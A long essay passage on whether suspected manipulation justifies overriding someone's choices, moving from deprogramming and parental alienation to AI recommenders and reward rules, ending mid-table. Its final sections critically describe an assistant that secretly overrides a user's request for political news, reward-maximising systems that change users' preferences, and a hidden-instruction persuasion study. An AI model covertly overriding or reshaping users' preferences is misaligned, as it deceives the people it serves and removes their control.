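Critics of deprogramming objected that anyone in the position of Ruth's parents could use the corrective argument to dismiss whatever choices they disliked. To use it, her parents must decide whether her church manipulated her, and according to premise 5 they are entitled to decide this. Her doctors can treat her diabetes without making that judgment. Her parents also dislike the life she has chosen, which gives them a motive to find manipulation behind it.

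This objection combines three complaints that need different answers. One is that other people influence everybody's choices, so the argument would discredit every choice. Another is that each side can accuse the other of manipulation, so Ruth's church could claim to be rescuing her from her parents. The last is that if Ruth's denial counts as a symptom of manipulation, nothing she says or does could show the diagnosis is wrong.

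### Everyone's choices have outside influences

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz wrote of the word "brainwashing" that "we reserve this term for influences of which we disapprove," in a passage that Robbins quotes. Edgar Schein, whose model of coercive persuasion also covered fraternities and the army, likewise argued that people objected to the process mainly when they detested its result.

Ruth's parents chose her school, took her to their church when she was four, and let her know which careers would please them. If influence alone discredits a choice, it discredits her plan at 21 to become a teacher, her decision at 23 to stay on the farm, and her parents' wish to have her home. The corrective argument would then be useless, because nobody would have an uninfluenced choice to restore.

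Economists had a similar dispute about advertising. In 1958 John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that hardly anyone would want music or literature without the example of other people, and that this doesn't make the desire for them unimportant.

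Hayek was right that a desire can come from other people and still be worth satisfying. But while a friend who lends you a novel and a salesman who lies about a mattress both affect what you buy, only the salesman leaves you with a false belief. The objection that everyone is influenced by others therefore refutes a deprogrammer's argument if it points only to influence, but not if it points to a lie or a threat.

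Deprogrammers and their allies often pointed only to influence. New York's vetoed guardianship bill of 1981, for example, let a court infer coercive persuasion from repetitious chants or intense peer pressure that induced guilt. Robbins asked what pressure would not count as coercive under such a broad definition. A Catholic who says the rosary every evening would meet the condition about chants, and most teenagers would meet the one about peer pressure.

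### Each side can accuse the other

Suppose the leaders of Ruth's church reason as follows. Her parents trained her from infancy to value money and a career, kept her away from other religions, and made her feel guilty whenever she disappointed them. Any wish she has to go home is a product of their manipulation. The church may therefore hide her from her family until she can think clearly. This argument uses the same five premises as the deprogrammers' case, and if those premises allow her parents to take her from the farm, they seem to allow the church to take her back.

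People have long made such accusations. Introvigne, in *Brainwashing*, describes how Romans suspected the early Christians of winning converts by magic, and how medieval Christians later suspected the Waldensians, a sect they considered heretical, of the same. In the eighteenth century, a London hospital admitted 93 patients in one year diagnosed with "Methodism". In the nineteenth, it was mostly Methodists who accused the Mormons of converting people by mesmerism, an early name for hypnotism. An 1855 book claimed that the Mormon prophet Joseph Smith had bought the secret from a German peddler, but historians have found no trace of the peddler.

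After Trump supporters attacked the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021, commentators said that the rioters had been brainwashed, and some of the rioters believed the same about their critics. Introvigne is himself a party to the dispute over new religions. He rejects the theory of brainwashing, and activists call scholars like him cult apologists.

Robbins explains how two groups can look at similar conduct and each see manipulation only in what the other does. Any social process can be described from the inside, as participants experience it, or from the outside, as a sceptical observer would see it. Critics of the new religions described recruiters' affection from the outside, as a technique called "love bombing". But when former converts enthused about the warm, family-like atmosphere of the centres where they stayed after deprogramming, the critics accepted that description. Defenders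 took converts' happiness at face value and treated deprogramming as mind control.

Both sides also discounted inconvenient witnesses. Two critics of the groups suggested that converts deny having been deceived because admitting it would conflict with their faith. Robbins points out that the critics didn't apply this reasoning to angry former members, whose anger would equally conflict with admitting that nobody had deceived them.

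Both sides also have motives for their positions. Richardson calls the brainwashing claim a "social weapon" against unpopular groups. But *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept 2000 to Mid 2007* (2008) points out that the groups need to avoid the label to protect their public image, and that some have issued statements dismissing the idea. It adds that scholars on both sides have reputations at stake. A motive is a reason to check what someone says, but a group with a strong motive to deny lying to recruits may still be telling the truth.

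This history shows that the accusation is easy to make, but not that every such accusation is false or that both sides in a particular dispute have equally good evidence. For example, Ruth's recruiters did lie to her about having a religious connection, and she may have no similar complaint about her parents.

### Denial as a symptom

Scholars of new religions rejected the theory of brainwashing partly because they found it circular, according to Introvigne. Its supporters held that certain groups were cults because they used brainwashing, and that they must have used it because nobody would freely accept such strange beliefs. The accusation then rests entirely on the strangeness of the belief, and the convert's protest that she accepted it freely makes no difference.

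Supporters can make the reasoning fit other evidence too. When surveys found that most workshop guests never joined and many members left without help, one supporter of the theory suggested that these people lacked the traits that made others vulnerable. The theory can therefore explain Ruth's choice whether she stays (the group controls her) or leaves (she wasn't vulnerable). Robbins concluded that figures on recruitment and turnover could never settle the dispute.

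That conclusion is too pessimistic, because supporters could say in advance which people are vulnerable and how many of them will join. Most recruits to demanding sects are young, unattached people with little to lose. Robbins himself says that if a group recruited a disproportionate number of middle-aged executives with large families and satisfying friendships, there would be reason to suspect a coercive device.

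In *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law*, Robbins reports that two sociologists compiled a list of ten supposed signs of mental captivity in Unification Church members. The signs include a fixed smile, a glassy stare, a monotonous voice, cheap clothes, physical debility, and hyperactivity with extreme nervousness. Listless, restless, and cheerful converts would all show at least one of these signs.

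Deprogrammers were right that a sincere denial is only weak evidence against manipulation, but that doesn't make it evidence for manipulation. Ruth's denial would support the diagnosis only if manipulated people were more likely than others to deny being manipulated, and people who haven't been manipulated nearly always deny it.

### How much a disliked choice shows

A young adult's choice to join a group can be weak evidence of manipulation, though it may seem like good evidence to a parent who dislikes the group. Suppose recruiters manipulate 50 out of 1,000 young adults, and 90 percent of those 50, or 45 people, join a group that their parents dislike. Suppose also that 40 percent of the other 950, or 380 people, join such a group for reasons of their own. Then only 45 of the 425 who joined, or about 11 percent, were manipulated.

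Altogether 425 people have joined, and recruiters manipulated 45 of them, or about 11 percent. The same calculation in probabilities is:

0.05 × 0.90 ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.045 ÷ 0.425 ≈ 0.106

A parent who infers manipulation from the choice alone will be wrong about eight or nine times out of ten, even though manipulation nearly always leads to that choice. The mistake is to assume that because most manipulated people join, most people who join were manipulated. If all 425 deny that anyone manipulated them, the share who were manipulated is still 11 percent.

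Evidence about how the choice came about can change the answer a great deal. Suppose 36 of the 45 manipulated members joined without knowing who ran the group because recruiters had concealed it, and 19 of the other 380 didn't know either, perhaps because the friend who brought them forgot to say. Recruiters then manipulated about 65 percent of the 55 members who joined without knowing, but only about 2 percent of the 370 who knew.

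A parent who learns that recruiters hid the group's name has grounds for worry that a parent who merely hates the group lacks. But even 65 percent is only an estimate for premise 1. It leaves a 35 percent chance that nobody manipulated the person, and it doesn't show that she can't decide now.

A choice is better evidence of manipulation when very few people would otherwise make it. If only 1 percent of the other 950 joined, or about 10 people, then 45 of the 55 members would be there because of manipulation. But this assumes that recruiters succeed nine times out of ten, far more often than Eileen Barker's figures suggest. If they succeed only one time in ten, manipulation accounts for 5 of 15 members, and the other 10 joined for other reasons even though the choice is rare.

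To infer manipulation from a choice, a parent has to know how many people would make it without being manipulated. Someone who finds a way of life repellent will have trouble estimating that number, because he can't imagine wanting to live that way.

### Cinnamon rolls and mortgages

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller relied on such an estimate in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They define "phishing" as getting people to do things that serve the phisherman's interest but not their own, and argue that free markets produce a great deal of it. LSE's *Book Review* (2015) welcomed the book as a timely answer to free-market dogma and agreed that people's psychological biases make them easy targets. Kling was much less impressed in *Phools and Their Money*.

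Akerlof and Shiller say that phishing leads people to make decisions that "no one could possibly want". This amounts to claiming that almost nobody would make these choices without manipulation. One of their first cases is Cinnabon, which sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping centres, where passers-by will notice the smell. Kling objects that most people walk past without buying, and that nobody mistakes the rolls for health food. He thinks Akerlof and Shiller show only that they disapprove of the customers' choice, when they needed an objective way to distinguish manipulating people from selling them what they want.

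The writer Sarah Skwire made a harsher version of this criticism in 2015. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as finding "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" and of a lower social class than Akerlof and Shiller. In her view, the two had decided that certain choices were too irrational for anyone to make freely, and had inferred manipulation from that.

Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, leaves open whether Skwire is right about the book but draws a general warning from her criticism. He believes that manipulation can undermine autonomy, but he writes in the 2026 revision that this is no reason to suspect that people who choose differently from us must have been manipulated. He thinks it would be ironic and unjust if a principle that protects autonomy were used against people whose situations, needs and values we don't understand.

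Noggle's warning doesn't rule out better evidence. Kling agrees that most people choosing a mortgage can't work out the best deal from the information they receive, so they are open to exploitation. One can test for exploitation here by showing a borrower what the loan will cost and asking whether she would still have signed. If she says no, she is the one objecting to the loan. A man who buys another cinnamon roll knowing exactly what is in it has already shown that he would still choose it when informed.

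### Speaking for someone's "real" self

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how this kind of reasoning works in politics. He distinguished negative freedom, roughly the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, being one's own master. He thought that the desire for self-mastery was genuine, but that rulers had used it to repress people in the name of liberty.

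Berlin describes an argument that first divides a person into a rational higher self and a lower self of passing desires. Somebody else then claims to know what the higher self wants, and may identify it with a nation, a class or a church. He can now ignore everything the person says, on the grounds that only her lower self is speaking. John Clark's theory that converts had an "original" personality and an "imposed" one allowed deprogrammers to dismiss what converts said in the same way.

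Berlin contrasted this with ordinary paternalism, where the man using force can admit it. If he says that the other person's real self has already agreed, he no longer thinks he is coercing anyone, so he has less reason to stop. Philosophers as well as dictators used the idea of a real self. According to *A Third Concept of Liberty*, in the London Review of Books, Berlin's wording closely follows the British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, who had drawn on T. H. Green's analysis of freedom.

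An addict who hates his craving also disowns part of himself, but he himself decides which desire is his own. Berlin's criticism applies when somebody else decides this for him and treats his disagreement as coming from the wrong self.

The German-American Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse applied the corrective argument to a whole society in his 1965 essay "Repressive Tolerance". He argued that the mass media, advertising and the organisation of work had indoctrinated most people so thoroughly that they repeated their rulers' opinions as their own, and that free debate therefore favoured those in power. He thought people had to escape this indoctrination before they could become autonomous, and that to escape it they would need information slanted the opposite way.

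Marcuse openly argued that society should withdraw toleration of speech and assembly from movements that promoted aggression, armament, chauvinism or racial and religious discrimination, and from those that opposed extending public services such as medical care. In practice this meant tolerating the left but not the right. He said that everyone who had learned to think rationally and autonomously would be qualified to draw these lines. But if indoctrination is as thorough as he believed, few people would qualify, and they would presumably recognise one another by their agreement with his view of society.

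In a 1968 postscript, Marcuse denied that he wanted a dictatorship of intellectuals. He said the alternative to the existing system was a struggle for real democracy, and that unelected elites already shaped public opinion. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks debate is free as long as no censor interferes. But while it supports giving more people access to newspapers and broadcasting, it does not support silencing people who oppose public medical care.

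The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attacked the essay in a short book on Marcuse in 1970. He asked how Marcuse had escaped the indoctrination that affected everybody else. If Marcuse had done it by reading and arguing, other people could too, and they needed the chance to hear all sides. MacIntyre also denied that a minority could liberate people from above, because treating people as material for others to reshape makes them more passive.

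MacIntyre's best point was about the purpose of tolerance. Marcuse held that tolerance exists for the sake of truth, so a society need not tolerate what is clearly false and harmful. MacIntyre replied that it exists for the sake of rationality. Someone who reasons well can discover that a belief is false, but someone who holds a true belief because a censor removed the alternatives has no good grounds for it and may just as easily accept a false one next. So even a censor who was right about everything would fail to make people autonomous, which is what premise 3 requires.

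Marcuse's opponents could also use his argument. A conservative government that believed left-wing professors had indoctrinated their students could restrict those professors for the same reasons and say it was freeing the students to think.

### Children who refuse to see a parent

Family courts face a similar problem when parents separate and a child refuses to see one of them. In 1985 the American psychiatrist Richard Gardner proposed that many such children had "parental alienation syndrome", which he attributed to one parent programming the child against the other, together with the child's own contributions. One of his eight signs, the "independent-thinker phenomenon", was the child's insistence that the decision to reject the parent was entirely her own, so a child's denial that anyone had told her what to think counted as a symptom.

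Introvigne calls parental alienation theory a new version of brainwashing, and the comparison is fair for Gardner's parental alienation syndrome. But parents do sometimes turn a child against the other parent. A father may hide a mother's letters and then tell the child that she never wrote. A young child can't easily check this or get away from the father, and may lose a loving parent for years.

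Supporters of the idea, such as the psychiatrist William Bernet, now require more than the child's refusal. They also look for an earlier good relationship with the rejected parent, no abuse or serious neglect by that parent, alienating behaviour by the other parent, and signs in the child. This is a considerable improvement on Gardner's approach, because evidence could disprove some of these conditions.

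Critics reply that children often refuse contact with a parent for good reasons, especially fear, and that a violent parent can use the accusation of alienation to discredit a report of abuse. In a 2019 study of published American decisions from 2005 to 2014, the law professor Joan Meier and her colleagues found that courts were much less likely to believe a mother who reported abuse if the father accused her of alienation. Jennifer Harman and Demosthenes Lorandos examined a different set of decisions in 2021 and did not find this pattern. Meier's team disputed their methods. Researchers can't tell from published decisions how often the judges were right, because a written judgment isn't independent evidence of what happened at home.

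In 2021 Spain passed a law requiring public authorities to keep the supposed syndrome of parental alienation out of their decisions. In 2022 the United States Congress offered extra funding to states that tightened their rules on expert evidence and reunification treatment in custody cases involving abuse. In 2023 Reem Alsalem, the United Nations special rapporteur on violence against women, urged governments to prohibit the use of the concept of parental alienation in family cases.

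Since January 2024, California has barred judges from ordering reunification programmes that depend on cutting a child off from a parent she is attached to, or on hired transporters who take her by force. These methods closely resemble forcible deprogramming.

English courts take a middle course. In 2023 the head of the family courts, Sir Andrew McFarlane, accepted that alienation isn't a syndrome that a psychologist can diagnose, and that the judge must decide, as a question of fact, whether a parent has manipulated a child. Guidance from the Family Justice Council in December 2024 requires three findings: the child is resisting a relationship with a parent; the resistance is not due to that parent's own conduct or to another cause, such as ordinary attachment to the other parent; and the other parent's behaviour has led to it.

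This seems the best of the approaches, because the child's refusal only starts the inquiry. The judge has to look for innocent explanations and then identify something that a parent did. The approach can still go badly wrong if the judge overlooks abuse that happened in private. It also doesn't transfer easily to adults. The court would have to decide where a nine-year-old will live even if neither parent had manipulated her, but no one else needs to decide where Ruth will live.

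### Judging the process and not the belief

Defenders of the corrective argument can reply that they object to how a group obtained a person's commitment, not to what she believes. This answers the complaint that everyone's choices have outside influences, because a recruiter who lies about who he is does something an honest preacher doesn't, whatever either teaches.

The reply works only if it describes the process specifically. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and Robbins observed that anyone who can choose between broad and narrow definitions of brainwashing can prove whatever he wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anne Barnhill thinks it often matters less to agree on a definition than to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the charge and ask whether that feature is objectionable. For example, "they hid the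 name of the group until she had been there for two weeks" is a charge that someone can investigate, unlike "they controlled her mind".

In *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law*, Robbins notes that the law already punishes fraud and provides hearings for people who may lack capacity. He argues that a phrase like "mind control" combines the ideas of fraud and incapacity, so someone can suggest that a convert is incompetent without meeting the standard for proving it. He also thinks the phrase conceals a concern with the content of strange beliefs.

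A New York prosecution of Hare Krishna leaders illustrates the danger. Prosecutors claimed the movement had illegally imprisoned converts through mind control, and an assistant district attorney called its members an army of zombies who could undermine the government. In 1977 the judge in *People v. Murphy* warned that treating rituals, daily activities and teachings as a form of restraint was "fraught with danger". A charge of physically locking converts in would not have required evidence about the rituals.

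One practical test is to describe what happened without naming the group or its doctrine, then imagine that a group one admires had done it. Five hours of sleep, no newspapers and little contact with home could describe a strict monastery or basic military training. Someone who would leave a novice monk alone should leave Ruth alone too, unless they can point to another difference, such as a lie. Anthony argued that laws in this area should likewise name practices that are unequivocally harmful and apply equally to conventional religions. Supporters of such a rule have to accept that it may condemn a respectable seminary that hides its conditions from applicants.

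A test for manipulation that ignored beliefs altogether would miss useful evidence. Suppose Ruth believes that her parents have stopped writing to her, when in fact the church has been keeping their letters. An investigator can check this belief, find that it is false, and trace it to what the church did. A belief about God gives the investigator nothing similar to check. The content of a belief can therefore show where to look for manipulation, but an investigator who dislikes the belief still has to look for evidence of it.

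A rule that only the process matters also doesn't prevent someone from seeing hidden manipulation everywhere. A father who already treats Ruth's denial as a symptom can accept the rule and then cite her denial as proof that the process was manipulative.

### One's own side and the outside judge

Applying the test to oneself answers the complaint that each side can accuse the other. If Ruth's parents object that the church isolated her, they should ask whether they plan to isolate her too. The same test can give different results for the two sides. Parents who tell Ruth the truth and let her leave come out better than recruiters who lied to her, while parents who lock her in come out worse.

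Robbins made this kind of consistency argument against forcible deprogramming. Its defenders complained that converts had never really consented to join. Robbins noted that deprogramming is also done without consent, so a lack of consent can't justify it. He also doubted that a right to free thought, which the converts had not claimed, should override the religious freedom they had claimed.

People tend to be generous when they test themselves, which is a good reason to require an outside judge. This also partly answers the complaint about mutual accusation, because someone with no stake in the quarrel can ask both sides the same questions. But a person can be neutral between Ruth's parents and her church and still share her parents' idea of a sensible life. The doctors who treated Methodism as an illness, for example, may have had no personal quarrel with their patients.

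A judge therefore needs to hear from Ruth and to apply a standard that doesn't depend on sympathy, such as whether she can understand and weigh the decision. Even then, the procedure fails if the judge relies on an expert who counts her denial as a symptom, because the court would be approving a diagnosis that no evidence could overturn.

### Allowing for the answer "I want to stay"

Committing beforehand to accept that the person may decide to stay does answer the complaint about denial. Ruth's parents could say that if she spends a week away from both them and the church, hears the main criticisms, speaks privately to someone she trusts and still wants to go back, they will stop trying to override her. They would then have named an outcome that would count against their view. Toru Goto's relatives, who confined him for more than twelve years, evidently had no such stopping point.

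The parents may object that a person under real control would go back too. Some would, so the decision isn't proof, but it can still be evidence if manipulated people are less likely than others to stay under these conditions. In the earlier example, 55 people joined without knowing who ran the group, and recruiters had manipulated 36 of them. Suppose all 55 agree to such a week, and 30 percent of the 36 then choose to stay, compared with 90 percent of the other 19. About 11 manipulated people and 17 others would stay, so the share of manipulated people would fall from 65 percent of those who joined to 39 percent of those who stay.

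A supporter of deprogramming would have to show that the week makes no such difference, or accept that the result counts against the diagnosis. Under this commitment, those 11 people will go back even though their parents are right about what the recruiters did. But on this evidence nobody can tell the 11 from the 17 who made up their own minds, and forcing all 28 to leave would mostly override people whom nobody had manipulated.

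## How an AI system could apply the argument to users shaped by algorithms

An AI system that selects what people read could often override their choices without their noticing, which Ruth's parents can't do to her. Suppose Sam asks his AI assistant for more political news. His viewing history, which the assistant can access, included almost no politics before a recommender system began suggesting political videos two years ago. The assistant could do what he asks, or it could treat his request as a product of those recommendations and quietly send him less politics than he wants.

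The second course relies on the same five premises as a deprogramming. Premise 1 becomes the claim that earlier recommendations manipulated Sam into wanting political news, and premise 2 the claim that his request therefore deserves no respect. Premise 3 becomes the prediction that seeing less politics will restore preferences that are his own. Under premise 4, the assistant may ignore his clear request and hide that it did so, though this would normally wrong him. Under premise 5, the assistant, or the company that trained it, may decide that all this is true of Sam.

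A feed could apply the same reasoning without any conversation by giving a lower rank to the posts Sam usually clicks on. Researchers already test rankings with corrective aims. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own on 9,386 social media users, and four of the five were meant to reduce political polarisation. Unlike Sam, those users had given informed consent.

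The wrong done to Sam is much smaller than a kidnapping, since nobody locks him in a room. But a convert held behind nailed windows at least knows that someone is trying to change her mind, and Sam may never find out. If he keeps opening political posts, a system that assumes his taste is artificial can also count each click as further evidence of the feed's influence, just as Ruth's denials were treated as symptoms.

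### Taking the algorithm away

Premise 1 requires at least that feeds change what people think or want. The first large experiments found little sign of this. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

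*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another experiment from the same election. The researchers cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures changed, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

Both experiments changed the feeds of people who were already using them, so they can't rule out that feeds shape political opinions. If a feed had changed these people's opinions years earlier and the change had lasted, taking the algorithm away would also have had no effect.

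*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found some evidence of immediate effects. Twitter users reported how they felt about each political side after reading individual posts. Posts the platform selected for engagement left them warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from a chronological timeline did. But these reactions may have lasted only minutes.

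### Switching X's feed on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They could test both changes because roughly a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

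| Outcome | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched to the algorithm | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users who switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

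Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations overall, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. It did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other one. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these political attitudes, even though that comparison included about three times as many people and was therefore more likely to detect an effect.

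The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed users about 20 percent more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, 27 percent more posts from political activists, and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. People who were new to the algorithm began following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these choices would still affect what people saw after they returned to it. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds available to each group afterwards and found 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in the feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm.

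This evidence suggests that switching an algorithm off doesn't undo the effects of switching it on, at least within seven weeks. That weakens premise 3. To return Sam to his earlier views, his assistant couldn't just stop recommending political videos. It would have to work against his current tastes and subscriptions, which is a much larger interference and needs a much stronger justification.

The result isn't conclusive, because Gauthier and colleagues never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Unlike those who gained the algorithm, those who lost it had mostly been content with X's default setting. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait such as a desire for control might explain part of it. The effects also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

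Some influence fades by itself. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a pilot in which a hidden instruction made an AI assistant defend social media whenever the subject came up. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations while the instruction was active, but only 0.03 remained nine weeks after it was removed. The effect may have faded because a conversation doesn't leave behind a list of followed accounts.

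### Pushing the other way

A feed can do more than stop manipulating its users. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder X's algorithmic feed for 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, some users spent a week seeing far fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, while others saw more.

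People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than a comparison group, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. The survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

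This symmetry shows that a feed can push feelings either way, but not that a well-designed feed can repair what a bad one did. The experiment measured changes from how people felt that summer. Nobody knows how warmly they would have felt if they had never used X, so nobody can say whether the gentler feed brought them closer to that level or took them past it.

All the participants had agreed to take part, and about three quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. A company could therefore probably make a correction of this size without most of its users noticing.

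Changing one person's feed may also miss much of what algorithms do. Ranking rewards some kinds of post, so it can change what people write as well as what they read. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a whole network and finds that chronological feeds consistently make political debate less segregated, an effect that studies of individual attitudes can't detect. If that is right, changing everyone's feed may be justified, but the finding gives Sam's assistant no reason to try to change Sam's views.

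### From an average to one user

These experiments support the claim that some feeds shift some people's views a little. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that manipulation produced Sam's particular taste. Inferring the second claim from the first takes two further steps.

The first step is from the average effect to the individual user. In the X experiment, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithm called the Trump investigations unacceptable, about 5.5 percentage points more than among those who stayed off it. If the algorithm moved nobody the opposite way, about 22 percent of the people who held this view after switching held it because of the switch (5.5 ÷ 25.2). The other 78 percent would have held it anyway, so a system that discounted the view in every user of the algorithm would be wrong about that 78 percent. Given the experiment's margin of error, the 22 percent could be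 anywhere from about 3 to 40 percent.

The assistant has more evidence about Sam than his group's average, since it can see that his interest in politics came after the recommendations. But that interest could also have come from a new job in local government or an election that began that month.

The second step goes from influence to manipulation. As with Ruth's recruiters, anyone who alleges manipulation has to name something the platform did, and the share of posts from each side doesn't show what it did. Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, discusses such a charge in *Recommended Selves* (2026). In a leaked strategy document, Facebook said it could work out when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". A company that timed advertisements to those moments would be exploiting a weakness, whatever it was selling.

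### When satisfying people includes changing them

Even if premise 1 is true of Sam, the assistant needs a rule for deciding which of his preferences to serve, and researchers have found such a rule surprisingly hard to write. Developers commonly train AI systems to maximise a reward, a number that represents how well an outcome satisfies people. If the system can also influence people's preferences, changing those preferences may be the easiest way to get a high reward.

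Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the reward function that a person in that state would use to judge the system's actions. Those actions can change θ, so the same action may get different scores depending on which version of the person is judging.

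The main example Carroll and colleagues give is a user called Bob. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him is the best policy over any period longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective.

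The corrective argument starts with Bob after his conversion, when he sincerely asks for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count and find a serious problem with each.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the user has at the end | Permits any influence the user ends up approving of |
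| Initial reward | Those the user had at the start | Can lock the user into them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
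| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must rate the system at least as well as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A deprogrammer in effect used the privileged reward, treating the family's idea of the convert's real wishes as the correct one. Anyone who defends deprogramming by citing a former member's later gratitude is using the final reward. Under that rule, converting Bob to conspiracy theories also counts as a success, because he ends up pleased.

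Carroll and colleagues proposed the last rule themselves. It protects every version of the person, but the two versions of Bob want opposite things, so doing nothing is the only policy it allows.

Doing nothing looks harmless in this example because of how they set it up: whenever the system stops, Bob goes back to his original state. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, build a similar return into a model of opinion. When a user ignores a recommendation, the next opinion is

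x_k = [α ÷ (α + β)] × x_0 + [β ÷ (α + β)] × x_(k−1)

Here x_k is the user's opinion at step k, x_(k−1) is the opinion one step earlier, and x_0 is the "innate" opinion the user began with. The weights α and β set how strongly the innate opinion and the latest opinion affect the next one. If the two weights are equal, each step without a click halves the distance back to x_0, so a user who stops clicking altogether gradually returns to his innate opinion.

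The model assumes this return without giving evidence for it. The assumption may be true of a passing craze, but the X experiment suggests that it is false of some political attitudes. If Bob stays a conspiracy theorist after the recommendations stop, doing nothing leaves the earlier influence in place.

We can't settle mathematically which version of Bob should count. Suppose the system nags him to practise the piano, which he hates at first and then comes to love. The rewards could be the same as before, yet most people would be glad for him. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that a different story with the same structure as their example can make the influence seem desirable. The two stories differ in what the system did and whether the new activity is any good, and neither appears in the rewards.

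### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the assumption that any system people use for long will change their preferences. They propose several limits on such change. The one they call bounded influence compares the user's preferences under the system with the preferences the same user would have under some reference policy:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t])

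J = Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T)

The system is acceptable only if J ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the time step, running from 0 to the last step, T.
- θ_t is the user's preferences at time t.
- π is the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do.
- π0 is the reference policy, which supplies the baseline.
- E_π[θ_t] is the user's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy, averaged over the ways things might turn out. E_π0[θ_t] is the same under the reference policy.
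- d measures the distance between two sets of preferences.
- Δ(t) is therefore the gap between system and baseline at time t, and J is the sum of these gaps.
- B is the total influence allowed, and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Using averages creates a loophole. If a system is equally likely to push Sam down to 10 percent political content or up to 60, the average is 35, so the system counts as having no influence when the baseline is also 35. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by comparing the full range of possible outcomes with what would happen if the system did nothing. Kanwal and Tran also describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the user is from the baseline at any moment.

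A more serious difficulty is that they leave the choice of π0 open. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction, discrimination or violence, and that intervention may then be needed to preserve agency. That exception is a limited version of the corrective argument. Somebody has to decide which users it covers, and the formula provides no way to do so.

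### Sam at 20, 35 and 60 percent

The choice of baseline can change whether the argument supports a given correction. Suppose 20 percent of what Sam wanted to read was political before he joined the feed, and 60 percent is now. Without the feed, the share would still have risen to 35 percent, because an election was coming and his friends talked about it. His assistant proposes to bring it back to 20 percent, which would also undo the change that the feed didn't cause.

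This is a large shift of 40 points from what he wants now. It returns him exactly to what he wanted before the feed, but it overshoots what he would have wanted without the feed by 15 points, because the assistant has also removed an interest he would have developed anyway.

To apply bounded influence, suppose the assistant moves him 10 points a week, so that he wants 50, 40, 30 and then 20 percent at the end of four successive weeks. Let d be the difference in percentage points, B be 70 and δ_max be 30.

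| Baseline | Weekly gaps if the assistant moves Sam to 20% | Total | Allowed? | Weekly gaps if it leaves him at 60% | Total | Allowed? |
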